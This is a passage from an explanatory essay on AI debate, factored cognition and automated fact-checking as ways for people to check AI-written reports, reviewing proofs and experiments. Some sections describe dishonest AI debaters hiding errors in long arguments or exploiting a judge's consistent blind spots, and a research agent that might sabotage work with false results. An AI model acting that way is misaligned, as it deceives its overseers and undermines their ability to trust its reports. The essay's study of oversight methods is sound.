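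In one of their examples, a claim counts as true if most published papers on it are sound and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says 66 support her claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Checking one of the 66 at random exposes her at least 26% of the time, and checking ten does so about 95% of the time. If she says only 50 papers support her claim, a single error could overturn it, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure.

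The same reasoning applies to arguments in which every part is necessary.

| Alice's argument | Fewest false parts if her conclusion is false | Chance that one random check finds one |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim | 17 of 66 | 26% |
| 5 conditions, all necessary | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 1 of 50 | 2% |
| 100 steps, all necessary | 1 of 100 | 1% |

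Li and colleagues measure this fragility by fractional block sensitivity, written *ρ*. For an argument with two-thirds support, like the one in the first row, *ρ* is about 4. With *d* levels of splitting, each run of the debate catches a false conclusion with probability at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ. For *ρ* = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 runs are enough for a 95% chance of catching it. Checking everything would take 99³, or about 970,000, judgements.

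They also proved that no other rules can do much better. Any protocol that uses the judge only to answer questions needs at least on the order of *ρ*ᵈ questions, so more skilful debaters can't make a fragile argument checkable with just a few. Further progress would need some other way of using human judgement, perhaps one that draws on knowledge of how people reach their answers.

Even 190 judgements would be a lot for one line of the pipe report, and that figure assumes the judge never makes a mistake. If the judge errs at random on 1% of final questions, an honest Alice would survive all 190 runs only about 15% of the time, so the council couldn't reject a claim because of one failure. It would have to distinguish an honest Alice, who fails 1% of runs, from a dishonest Alice, who fails at least 2.5%, and that takes several hundred runs.

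Still, the result suggests that a report is easier to check if its conclusion would hold despite several mistakes than if it needs every step to be right. A reader could ask the system which single errors would change its recommendation. If the list is long, spot checks won't give much reassurance.

### When the judge is consistently wrong

A judge's consistent errors don't average out, and a debater can look for them. Judge hacking means winning by exploiting such errors, without being right.

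Suppose the council member is consistently wrong about 1% of small questions, perhaps because she misunderstands what "statistically significant" means. This would hardly matter if the questions were picked at random, but in a debate the debaters pick them. An honest argument with 300 steps contains three such questions on average, and if they are spread independently, there is a 95% chance that it contains at least one. If Bob is dishonest, he needs only one true step that the council member will wrongly reject.

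This is a problem for cross-examination because its great advantage was that the verdict depends on a single step. The problem gets worse as Bob gets better at predicting the judge. Extra judges, like extra workers in a tree, help only if they have different blind spots.

An honest Alice may be able to explain the step further or reach the same conclusion without it. But a liar can also build an argument whose false steps all fall where the judge is easily fooled. A theorem that allowed for the judge's errors would have to assume that an honest debater can avoid the judge's blind spots more easily than a liar can exploit them. That seems likely when the judge makes few mistakes and both sides can produce documents, but much less likely on a subject where most laypeople share the same wrong intuition.

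Training makes this worse. Irving told 80,000 Hours that a Go program trained only against a fixed, weak opponent learns to exploit that opponent's weaknesses but becomes bad at Go, so it loses heavily to a strong opponent. A debater trained for long enough against one judge could likewise get better at winning that judge's approval and worse at arguing for what is true. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) compares two possible explanations for how quickly this happens, which are how capable the judge is and how far ahead of the judge the debater is.

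### A safety case with gaps

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues (2025) try to work out what else would have to be true, if debate worked as a training method, before anyone could rely on the resulting system. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. The company trains the agent with debate to make it honest.

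| Premise | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The agent has become good at the debate game | Unproved. Training must explore enough strategies to find the winning ones, and the agent might avoid trying some of them |
| An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest | Proved only for idealised judges and certain kinds of argument. In general it still needs a solution to obfuscated arguments and good human judgements |
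| The agent stays honest while in use | Unproved. The plan is to keep training it during use |
| The setting can tolerate some errors | Depends on the use, so no general proof is possible |

Most of the theorems above concern the second premise. They provide little information about whether training will find the honest strategy, and debate will not help if the system never learns to play it well, even if honesty is the winning strategy.

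The fourth premise makes the sketch plausible for a research agent. The agent does many small tasks, so a company can tolerate bad results if they are rare and none is disastrous. The council could also tolerate errors about individual streets, but it has only one main decision to make. Training a system by debate might give the council a more honest adviser, but it wouldn't show whether this particular recommendation is right.

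### Yudkowsky and Irving

Even people who worry about advanced AI disagree sharply about whether researchers can close these gaps in time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for more than two decades, debated Irving for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. According to the transcript by gustaf (2026), they began by stating beliefs each expected the other to reject, and raised a hand to show how strongly they disagreed.

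Yudkowsky opened by saying that neither today's human institutions nor any that closely resemble them can make superintelligent AI safe, and Irving raised his hand high.

Irving disagreed despite his own doubts about current methods. In the 80,000 Hours interview two months earlier, he had said that nobody could prove, even in a simple mathematical model, that any oversight method in use would work for superintelligent systems. He thought the AI companies' mix of oversight, monitoring and training in good character could work, but that nobody had a strong argument that it would. He also wanted AI development to slow down immediately.

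Irving argues for continuing because partial results can still change what companies do. Resolution, the research organisation he co-founded, is working on several approaches at once, including scalable oversight and complexity theory, and doesn't need all of them to succeed. Showing that one algorithm fails in a simplified setting and another works would give companies a reason to switch. Irving also hopes that an AI system whose behaviour is already close to good might improve further as it helps to supervise its own training, though he accepts that it could also get worse.

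If Yudkowsky is right about institutions, though, better theorems won't be enough. Companies would still have to adopt the slower, more expensive methods while competing with one another, and notice when a proof's assumptions no longer held. Irving acknowledges much of this. He expects safe algorithms may cost more than unsafe ones, and thinks even a little pressure from governments could determine whether companies use the safe ones.

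The council's problem is milder, because the system that wrote the pipe report may have overlooked a study or misread a schedule but probably isn't trying to deceive anyone.

### From ideal judges to real readers

In the pipe debate, the council member checked a date but not Bob's statement that the chemical works poorly in acidic water. She believed that statement because Alice didn't dispute it. Under the theory, this is reasonable, since a strong opponent would have objected to a false statement. But if both debaters had learned the same mistake, as copies of one AI model easily can, neither would have objected, and the debate would have left her confident in a wrong answer.

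The theorems assume that the judge answers the last small question correctly. Whether she does depends on how often she misreads a table when tired, whether she remembers the third statement when she reaches the ninth, and how much she favours the answer she read first. A proof can show which arguments are easy to check and which rules reward lying, but it can't measure these human errors.

Debates in experiments also differ from those in the proofs. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the researchers told the AI debaters to use "both logical reasoning and persuasive rhetoric", limited them to three rounds, and forbade them to concede. In Irving and colleagues' game, a debater with no good reply gives up, so the judge can tell that it has none. If debaters can't concede, they keep talking, and the judge has to work out for herself when one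 has run out of answers.

Experiments have to test whether debate helps real people. But experiments that use short debates about passages of text can easily miss obfuscated arguments, the failure that worries theorists most, because they give a dishonest debater little room to hide an error in a long argument. Irving thinks most scalable oversight experiments since 2020 have been too weak to detect such arguments, and he wants researchers to build question sets designed to provoke them.

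## Experiments on splitting up reasoning and fact-checking

Ought tested factored cognition on people before language models were good enough to do the work. It gave each person only a little time or a little of the material, and measured whether the group could still reach the right answer.

### A relay of ten-minute turns

From September to November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked in relay on mathematical puzzles for Ought. Each player had ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone new to the puzzle. Players could read the whole problem and everything earlier players had written, so they were limited more by time than by information. One of the simpler puzzles asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers.

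The players started 40 puzzles and solved four. They spent 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle. Ought expected one player working alone to need 20 to 90 minutes. This comparison is rough because some puzzles got many more turns than others and 15 of the 40 never had more than five players. Ought concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person.

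The longest relay had 41 players and failed, probably because of one wrong line of code that no player found in their ten-minute turn. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the earlier attempts took a player's whole turn. Turns went better when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. But a player has to understand the problem fairly well to define such a task, and each had at most ten minutes.

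### Judging film reviews one step at a time

In 2019 Ought switched from having people solve problems to having them check experts' work, which is closer to what the reader of an AI-written report has to do. More than 60 people were taking part in its experiments by then.

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) used film reviews from Roger Ebert's website. An Ought employee, acting as the expert, read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. One example was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then wrote subclaims to support the claim and backed each one with quotes. A second expert added quotes that undermined the argument.

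The judges never saw the review. Some saw the main claim and its subclaims, and said how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw a single subclaim with its quotes. At least four people judged each step, and the argument passed only if every step did.

Ought analysed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. When judges saw the steps of the full argument, the procedure classified 34 of the 49 (69%) correctly. It accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true, but rejected 14 of the 24 true claims.

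This modest result depended on a rule that Ought chose after seeing the data. The rule passed a step if roughly the lowest rating from any judge was above 23%. Two other reasonable rules lowered accuracy to 59% and 55%. The judges disagreed widely about the same step, and on average leaned towards believing claims, including false ones. Adding a layer of subclaims made no clear difference, as a simpler version with only quotes reached 65%.

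Ought examined nine false claims that passed under a looser rule. In eight of them, the judges had overlooked that key evidence was missing. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. Both were true, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic take on history rather than its politics. The second expert could reply only with quotes from the review, so they couldn't point out that evidence was missing.

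Some true claims failed because the evidence for them was spread out. For example, a reviewer can spend two paragraphs describing the scenes that make a film avant-garde without calling it that, and no short quote conveys the overall effect.

Ought employees, who knew the experiment's purpose, chose claims that suited small trees. A report on lead pipes would have longer chains of inference, so judges would probably find it harder to assess.

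### From people to language models

Ought wanted to move on to trees five levels deep, and eventually to arguments about whole collections of books, but this would have taken a great deal of human work. The two-level arguments took about 7.5 judgements per step. A five-level tree with three subclaims at every split has 121 steps, so at the same rate, checking one claim would take about 900 judgements.

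This probably helps explain why Ought moved to language models, which can do thousands of small steps cheaply. In 2019 it was already testing whether a model could split up questions, with 30% accuracy on a set of complex web questions. After OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, Ought built the research tool Elicit on language models. (Researchers have since tried a related method, iterative subtask delegation, on lay raters.)

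OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) reports the best-known early trial with a model. Jeff Wu, Long Ouyang and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise short sections of a book, then to summarise the summaries until one remained. People could give feedback on each small summary without reading the book. Other people who had read the books rated the final summaries out of seven. About 5% of the model's summaries scored six, roughly the average for summaries written by people. Many of the model's summaries read like lists of events. A model summarising an early chapter doesn't have the later text that would show which details matter at the end.

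In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Justin Reppert and colleagues at Ought split up a model's reasoning to find where it went wrong. They wrote programs that broke a question about a scientific paper into steps, then looked for the step that failed and split it further or improved it. Accuracy at describing the placebo in a medical trial rose from 25% to 65%, and accuracy at judging whether patients had followed their treatment rose from 53% to 70%. The developers had correct answers to check against, which a reader with a new question wouldn't have.

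Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic asked whether a model's written reasoning actually produces its answer. If it doesn't, checking the reasoning is of little use. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), they had a model answer subquestions separately, without access to the original question, and then combine the answers. When the researchers altered or cut short the written steps, the final answer changed more often than it did with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, so it depended more on those steps. The answers were also somewhat less accurate.

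### A million steps without an error

The most impressive result so far is in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), which used the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks to another peg one at a time and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading models of the time mostly failed beyond five or six disks when they had to write out every move themselves.

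Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to separate runs of a small model, GPT-4.1-mini. Each run received the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The researchers collected answers to each step until one was three votes ahead of any other. They also threw out very long or wrongly formatted answers, because these were more likely to be wrong. The system got every move right.

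The arithmetic shows why voting at every step is so effective. Suppose a single answer is right with probability *p*, and the winner needs a lead of *k* votes. In the worst case, where all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, the chance of getting the step right is

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

If one answer in a thousand is wrong, a single run has essentially no chance of making a million correct moves. If an answer must lead by three votes to be accepted, the chance of an error at each step falls to about one in a billion, and the whole sequence succeeds 99.9% of the time. If one answer in a hundred is wrong, a lead of three gives only a 34% chance of success, but a lead of four raises it to 99%.

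This requires errors to be largely independent, and in the puzzle they were. When the researchers ran the model twice on the same 10,000 steps, it never got the same step wrong twice. Still, a few steps were unusually hard for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting.

Most of the features that made the puzzle tractable are missing from an analysis. The puzzle's strategy was known in advance, a short list of disk positions contained everything each worker needed, and any two correct answers were identical, so a program could count votes. Meyerson and colleagues call carrying out a known strategy "execution" and distinguish it from "insight", which includes working out how to divide the problem. They have only preliminary results on models dividing a problem themselves, and those are for multiplying long numbers.

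Runs of the same model may also share a mistaken belief about the subject of an analysis, which voting can't correct.

### Checking a report claim by claim

Checking an existing text avoids part of this difficulty, because the author has already written the argument. Most automatic fact-checkers work in roughly this way:

1. A model splits the report into single claims.
2. It searches for evidence on each claim, in the cited source or on the open web.
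3. It marks the claim as supported or unsupported, sometimes with grades in between.
4. A program adds up the marks.

*LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) gives examples from AI-written analysis of a retailer. A statement that operating income was $4.5 billion, up 8.5%, matched the company's annual filing. An average purchase of $89.11 appeared nowhere in the documents available for checking, so it counted as unverified rather than false. A statement that the company hadn't disclosed its comparable sales growth was wrong, because the filing discloses it.

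Errors can enter at the first step, when claims are extracted from the text. In a human review for *VeriFastScore* (2025), one tool missed claims in about 29% of cases. In half of those, it had extracted claims only from the last few sentences.

Taking a claim out of its paragraph can also change its meaning. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) discusses a claim that a man supported government regulations, extracted without the context that shows which regulations. A checker may then find that he opposed regulating AI or healthcare and mark the claim false, although the original sentence was correct.

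Some tools save effort by checking only whether each citation supports the sentence next to it. This skips every claim without a citation, as *DeepResearchEval* (2026) points out. It also assumes that the source exists, but *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports that 3% to 13% of links are made up.

### How accurate the checkers are

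Huang and colleagues, who had tested how well specialists check AI-written research reports, also tested automatic checkers on 621 claims from such reports. About 60% of the claims were supported. The last column below is an estimate based on their other figures.

| Checker | Accuracy | Supported claims it rejects | Unsupported claims it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling every claim supported | about 60% | none | all |
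| Four older claim-by-claim tools | 52.5–58.5% | 42–63% | 20–40% |
| GPT-Researcher, a deep research system used as a checker | 69% | 1% | about 75% |
| DeepFact-Eval, using GPT-4.1 | 83% | 12% | just over 20% |
| DeepFact-Eval, using GPT-5 | 87% | 8% | about 20% |

The older tools did no better than a checker that approves everything. They mostly compare a claim with short search results, but the evidence for a research claim is often scattered through a paper. The best checker in this comparison, the researchers' own DeepFact-Eval, isolated claims the least. It reads the whole report for context, keeps sentences intact and generates follow-up questions about each document it finds.

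DeepFact-Eval's score may be slightly inflated, because specialists had revised the answer key after seeing its verdicts. On two outside test sets, it agreed with the existing labels 82% and 85% of the time, and the researchers attribute many of the disagreements to faulty labels. Newer models would probably do better. With GPT-4.1, the full version cost $1.16 per claim, or about $350 for a report with 300 claims. Checking claims in groups of ten cut this to 21 cents per claim, but accuracy fell to 76%.

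In Huang and colleagues' most encouraging result, the specialists saw a checker's verdict and reasons and could then revise their own judgement. Over three such rounds, with better checkers each time, the specialists' accuracy rose from 60.8% to 90.9%. They didn't simply defer to the checker, because when a specialist was right and the checker wrong, the specialist held firm about five times in six. However, when both were wrong, no specialist found the right answer. Because the participants were specialists, the result doesn't show whether the council's members could resist a wrong verdict as well.

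Measurements of how many claims are unsupported vary widely. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put 303 questions to public AI search and deep research systems in August 2025. Among the deep research systems, the share of relevant statements that no listed source supported ranged from 12.5% for GPT-5 to 97.5% for Perplexity. An AI judge decided what counted as support, and its decisions correlated only moderately with people's (0.62).

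The choice of checker can matter as much as the choice of system. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) ran two checkers on the same 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search. One flagged 28.8% as unsupported and the other 11.0%, and only 8.7% were flagged by both. Both found the most unsupported claims in finance, so a checker may be better at showing where unsupported claims are concentrated than at counting them.

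A wrong number in an AI-written paper often has a real source. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, traced 256 numerical claims in papers by AI research agents back to the agents' own files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. A check that only looked for the number somewhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of these. A stricter checker also tested whether the surrounding words pointed to the right result. It was right about 78 of the 85 claims it approved, but it approved only about a quarter of all claims. Such a checker can show readers which numbers they can stop worrying about, but most of the numbers it rejected were traceable too, so a reader who treated them all as false would usually be wrong.

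### When every claim is true

A perfect claim checker would still miss some misleading reports, because true claims can mislead depending on their order. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test of this from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. They split each summary into events and had a model retell the events in a different order. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and later she goes out with John. If the outing comes first, it seems to have provoked the violence, even though each event is still true.

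The researchers measured how often a checker would score an honest summary above a misleading one, where guessing gives 50%. FActScore, a well-known tool that checks single facts, got 50.5%. GPT-4o-mini, which FActScore also used in this test, got 64.2% when it read the whole text instead. Stronger models would probably do better than this when reading the whole text, but they wouldn't improve FActScore's result much, because a checker that sees one event at a time can't see the order of events.

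Zheng and colleagues improved on the tools that check one fact at a time by adding a check on the order of events. This covers one kind of relation between claims, but a policy report depends on many others, such as whether one thing caused another or whether a result from one place applies elsewhere.

Omissions are even harder to catch, because there is no sentence to check. The pipe report could correctly state that lead levels fell in four towns after chemical treatment and leave out two towns where they rose. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) has a label for evidence that supports a claim until the reader learns the missing context, but its method for repairing claim-by-claim checks doesn't solve the problem of omissions.

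Venkit and colleagues asked loaded questions, such as why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels, and counted answers that didn't include points on both sides. This is a crude measure of one-sidedness, because an answer can mention both sides and still weigh them badly. GPT-5's deep research system had the fewest unsupported statements of the deep research systems they tested, yet 55% of its answers to such questions were one-sided. For the others, the figure was between 63% and 95%.

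Claim-by-claim checking works best when claims leave little room for interpretation. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes a system that turns financial claims into arithmetic and tests them against company filings. The system accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while other methods accepted between 6 and 92. The survey also found that none of the work it covered gives a criterion for when splitting a claim into parts preserves its truth.

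### Checking the whole argument

The accuracy figures for fact-checkers measure the share of sentences or numbers that a checker labelled correctly. Checking the argument also requires judging whether the conclusion follows from the claims. Ought's judges did this when they rated a main claim on the assumption that its subclaims were true, and they missed the gap in the argument about the film and China at this step. Splitting had made the step small enough to read in a minute, but a judge still had to know the review to see what was missing.

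Comparing two reports may reveal more than marking each one separately. Wu and colleagues tested this with 119 controlled revisions of reports, asking automatic judges whether each revision was better than, worse than or equal to the original. Their method combines separate marks with a side-by-side comparison of the two analyses, and looks up only the claims that could change the verdict. It scored 64.2%, while marking each report separately scored 37.8%. Random guessing would score about a third at best.

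The council could get a second report on the pipes from a different system, which might include the two towns that the first one left out. This wouldn't help if both systems had missed them.

After the film review experiments, Ought proposed a different remedy, which was to let the second expert state an objection in words, support it with quotes and face a rebuttal. That way, someone who had read the whole review could tell the judge what was missing.

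## Experiments with people judging AI debates

Ought's proposal to let a second expert object in words and face a rebuttal amounts to a debate. Several experiments have since tested whether people can judge debates on questions they couldn't answer themselves. The debates didn't help the judges in some experiments, but in others the judges did almost as well as people who had read the source. The results seem to depend largely on whether the debaters can show the judge evidence that settles the question.

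### Debates about stories the judge had not read

The first experiments found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked people who knew a long text to write convincing arguments for the right answer to a question and for a wrong one. The arguments did not make judges who hadn't read the full text more accurate. The researchers added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), but judges still did about equally well with or without the arguments.

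Michael and colleagues found the first clear gain from debate in 2023, using science fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Of the 19 participants, 12 belonged to a university debating team. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time when people debated, compared with 74% in consultancy, where a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4 in consultancy.

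In 52% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. In a debate, an opponent can supply that evidence. Mistakes in debates more often involved an honest debater who overlooked useful evidence (46%). In a third of the mistakes in debates, the judge stopped too early, after one round or immediately after changing sides.

Debate's advantage disappeared when GPT-4 did the arguing. Judges were right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy. GPT-4 repeated its quotes and rarely engaged with its opponent's points. It was also bad at persuading judges of wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it advised them wrongly, but only 74% of the time when it advised them correctly. When human advisers argued for the wrong answer, judges were right only 60% of the time.

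Judges did less well on stated confidence than on accuracy. Michael and colleagues scored them on the probability they gave to the right answer, with a large penalty for confident mistakes and a small one for each extra round. In three of the four conditions, all except debate between people, the average judge would have scored better by saying 50% at the start and stopping there.

By early 2024, AI debaters had improved. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4-Turbo on the same kind of story. They trained 30 judges and kept the 21 who agreed best with one another and explained their verdicts well. With only the question and two possible answers, people were right 60% of the time. Consultancy raised this to 78% and debate to 88%, about the same as for people who had read the story. Letting judges ask questions during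 a debate made no difference.

Judges in Khan and colleagues' study could also tell fairly well when they were right. After reading a debate, they were at least 75% confident on 65% of questions, and they answered 94% of those correctly.

The researchers then made the debaters more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and picking the most convincing one. AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. This supports Irving and colleagues' hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least for questions about a short story. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael notes that the AI judge believed consultants about 90% of the time, which made consultancy look worse. He adds that stronger debaters still led to more accurate verdicts in a later experiment with a better-calibrated judge.

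### What the hidden text contributes

Judges in these experiments began with almost no information. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge's first estimate was between 45% and 55%. Any genuine quote was therefore useful, and much of the rise from 60% to 88% in Khan and colleagues' study may come from having someone else read the story. Consultants also quote the story, so the ten-point gap between consultancy and debate better measures what an opponent adds.

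Even that gap combines the benefit of hearing a case for both answers with the benefit of hearing each side reply to the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) helps separate the two, though with an AI judge. In "double consultancy", the judge reads a separate case for each answer, and neither adviser responds to the other.

| Questions | One adviser | Two separate advisers | Debate |
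|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Harder | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

Hearing both cases accounts for nearly all of the gain on the easier questions and more than half of it on the harder ones. If this holds for people, a council member could get much of the benefit without running a debate, by asking an AI system for the best cases for replacing the town's lead pipes now and for waiting.

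The quotes also have to be genuine. Khan and colleagues say that without verified quotes, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge couldn't tell. Even a genuine quote is weaker evidence in a policy report than in fiction, because a story can't be wrong about its own plot, while a study of lead in drinking water can be outdated or contradict another study.

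Hiding the text from judges is somewhat realistic, though, because the council member could open all hundred of the pipe report's sources but probably won't. Michael and colleagues' judges were right 84% of the time after seeing an average of only 3.5% of the story. A debate that directed the council member to the few decisive passages would save her a lot of reading, although she would still have to understand them.

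### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, wanted judges with strong opinions about the subject of the debate, which people seldom have about the plot of a story they haven't read. They chose 68 people from a survey of 650 Americans. Half had mainstream beliefs about COVID-19, and half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work.

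The judges assessed factual claims such as "Pregnant women with coronavirus are at an increased risk of severe illness." They said whether the claim was true and how confident they were, then answered again after three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, in which they could ask questions. The AI advisers could cite reliable and unreliable websites, but judges saw only the arguments. Each session took about 11 minutes, and the researchers analysed 448 sessions of each kind.

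Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both belief groups, from 64.2% to 71.1% for mainstream judges and from 62.0% to 69.0% for sceptical judges. With consultancy, mainstream judges fell from 63.4% to 55.9%, while sceptical judges rose from 59.3% to 64.3%. Final accuracy was 15 points higher with debate than with consultancy for mainstream judges. For sceptical judges it was less than five points higher, a gap that could be due to chance.

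This is weaker evidence than it seems that debate can overcome mistaken beliefs. Sceptics began almost as accurate as mainstream judges, so their general views about the pandemic were a poor guide to which specific claims they would get wrong.

Debate's main advantage over consultancy was that judges who started with the right answer were more likely to keep it. Among judges who were at least 70% confident in a right answer at the start, 13% abandoned it after a debate, compared with 27% after consultancy. Among those who were at least 70% confident in a wrong answer, a third corrected themselves after a debate, compared with 42% after consultancy, though this difference could be due to chance.

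That is partly because consultancy can mislead judges. When the adviser argued for the wrong answer, with no opponent to defend the right one, about half of the judges who had started with the right answer gave it up.

Rahman and colleagues also measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. After 11 minutes of debate, judges therefore scored only slightly better than if they had always said 50%. They were most overconfident when they felt more than 80% sure.

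Debate's true advantage over consultancy could be smaller than ten points, because the debate judges were more careful than average and had practised the task. All 68 judges did consultancy first, and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These 51 don't seem to have known much more about COVID-19, since their first answers were only two points more accurate, but careful readers may gain more from any discussion.

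In a second study, GPT-4o acted as the judge and was told to answer as a particular participant would, using a persona that gave the person's age, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. After a debate, it was right 78.5% of the time if the debaters also knew the persona and 77.3% if they didn't. Without a persona, it was right 69.8% of the time, about the same as people. It is unclear why personas improved accuracy, because they contain no medical knowledge. They didn't make GPT-4o a better stand-in for the person, since it agreed with the matching human judge in 66% of debates with a persona and 68% without one.

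### Unfamiliar claims and no hidden text

The largest recent experiment used no hidden text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026, Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues analysed the answers of 507 people with no expertise in the subjects. The questions covered ten technologies and scientific developments, including quantum computers, printed organs and supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between two statements, read one exchange and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued in three turns of up to 100 words each. The researchers wrote the statements, and no outside expert checked them.

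One question was about American policy in the 1970s. The first debater said that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights and that Concorde was in commercial service by 1976. The other said that the government had only funded research and concluded that such flights weren't viable, adding that nobody can ban something that doesn't work. A quick search for Concorde would have settled this, but the researchers had told participants not to look anything up.

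Some participants also discussed the question in a group after reading the debate. The table gives accuracy before and after the debate or consultancy, but before any discussion.

| What people did | People | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |
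| Read a debate, then judged a related claim | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Questioned a single adviser | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The main result is the 16-point gain in accuracy in the first row. In that group, 19 people corrected a wrong answer and only four abandoned a right one. In consultancy, 16 people corrected a wrong answer and 18 abandoned a right one. Average confidence rose from 57% to 73% in consultancy, even though accuracy fell, and from 58% to 68% in debate.

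However, the first group started below the 50% expected from guessing. If some of them had guessed and been unlucky, they would probably have done better the second time whatever they read. Across all 324 people who answered the same question before and after a debate, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, which is a fairer estimate. The gain looks real, but is probably closer to ten points than sixteen.

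The unequal starting points also make it unclear whether debate worked better than consultancy. The consultancy group started ten points ahead of the main debate group and finished nine points behind. With so few people, the 95% range for that final difference runs from about six points in favour of consultancy to 24 in favour of debate. Debate looks clearly better when comparing how much each group changed, but that result relies on the debate group's low start. Even with all 324 debate readers included, the final gap is about ten points, give or take twelve. Adding people to the consultancy group would reduce the uncertainty most, since it had only 80.

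### Whether a debate changes what people believe

Carro and colleagues hoped that a debate would teach people more than the answer to one question. For example, someone who learns that supersonic airliners existed should also do better on a question about a Concorde accident. After the debate, people who judged a related claim were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as those who judged the debated claim. Carro and colleagues read this as a sign that the benefit carries over. It may, but the 95% range for the related claims runs from 49% to 67%, so these people could also have been guessing.

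The questions were well suited to testing prior beliefs because people with a wrong general belief would tend to choose the wrong statement. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never worked will probably doubt that anyone banned them. In the main debate group, accuracy rose from 20% to 44% among people with the wrong general belief and from 62% to 70% among those with the right one.

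People with the wrong general belief improved the most, as they also had the most room to improve, but they were still right less than 50% of the time in every format. These were weak beliefs about unfamiliar topics, so a council member who had campaigned for cheaper water bills might be harder to persuade.

### What 58% accuracy is worth

For someone with no idea of the answer, going from 50% to 58% accuracy means making 42 mistakes in every hundred decisions instead of 50. That could still be useful in training, where random errors average out, but it is of little use to a council making a single decision about its pipes.

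Readers could ignore any verdict they don't feel sure of. When Carro and colleagues kept only judgements with at least 85% confidence, accuracy rose to 75%, but only 28% of the judgements remained. The same method worked much better for Khan and colleagues, whose judges had seen genuine quotes.

Carro and colleagues' experiment measures how much people gain from arguments alone, which is the least favourable way to use a debate. A reader who could also look things up would probably do better than 58%. The debate about supersonic flight, for example, is useful mainly because it gives her something to search for, Concorde.

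Combining several people's judgments helps a little. Carro and colleagues sorted readers of the same debate into groups of three and took a majority vote, which was right 62.5% of the time. This is almost exactly what we would expect from three independent judges who are each right 59% of the time. Giving more weight to confident votes raised accuracy to 65.3%. Reaching 90% by majority vote would take more than 50 judges who are each right 59% of the time, even if their mistakes were completely independent.

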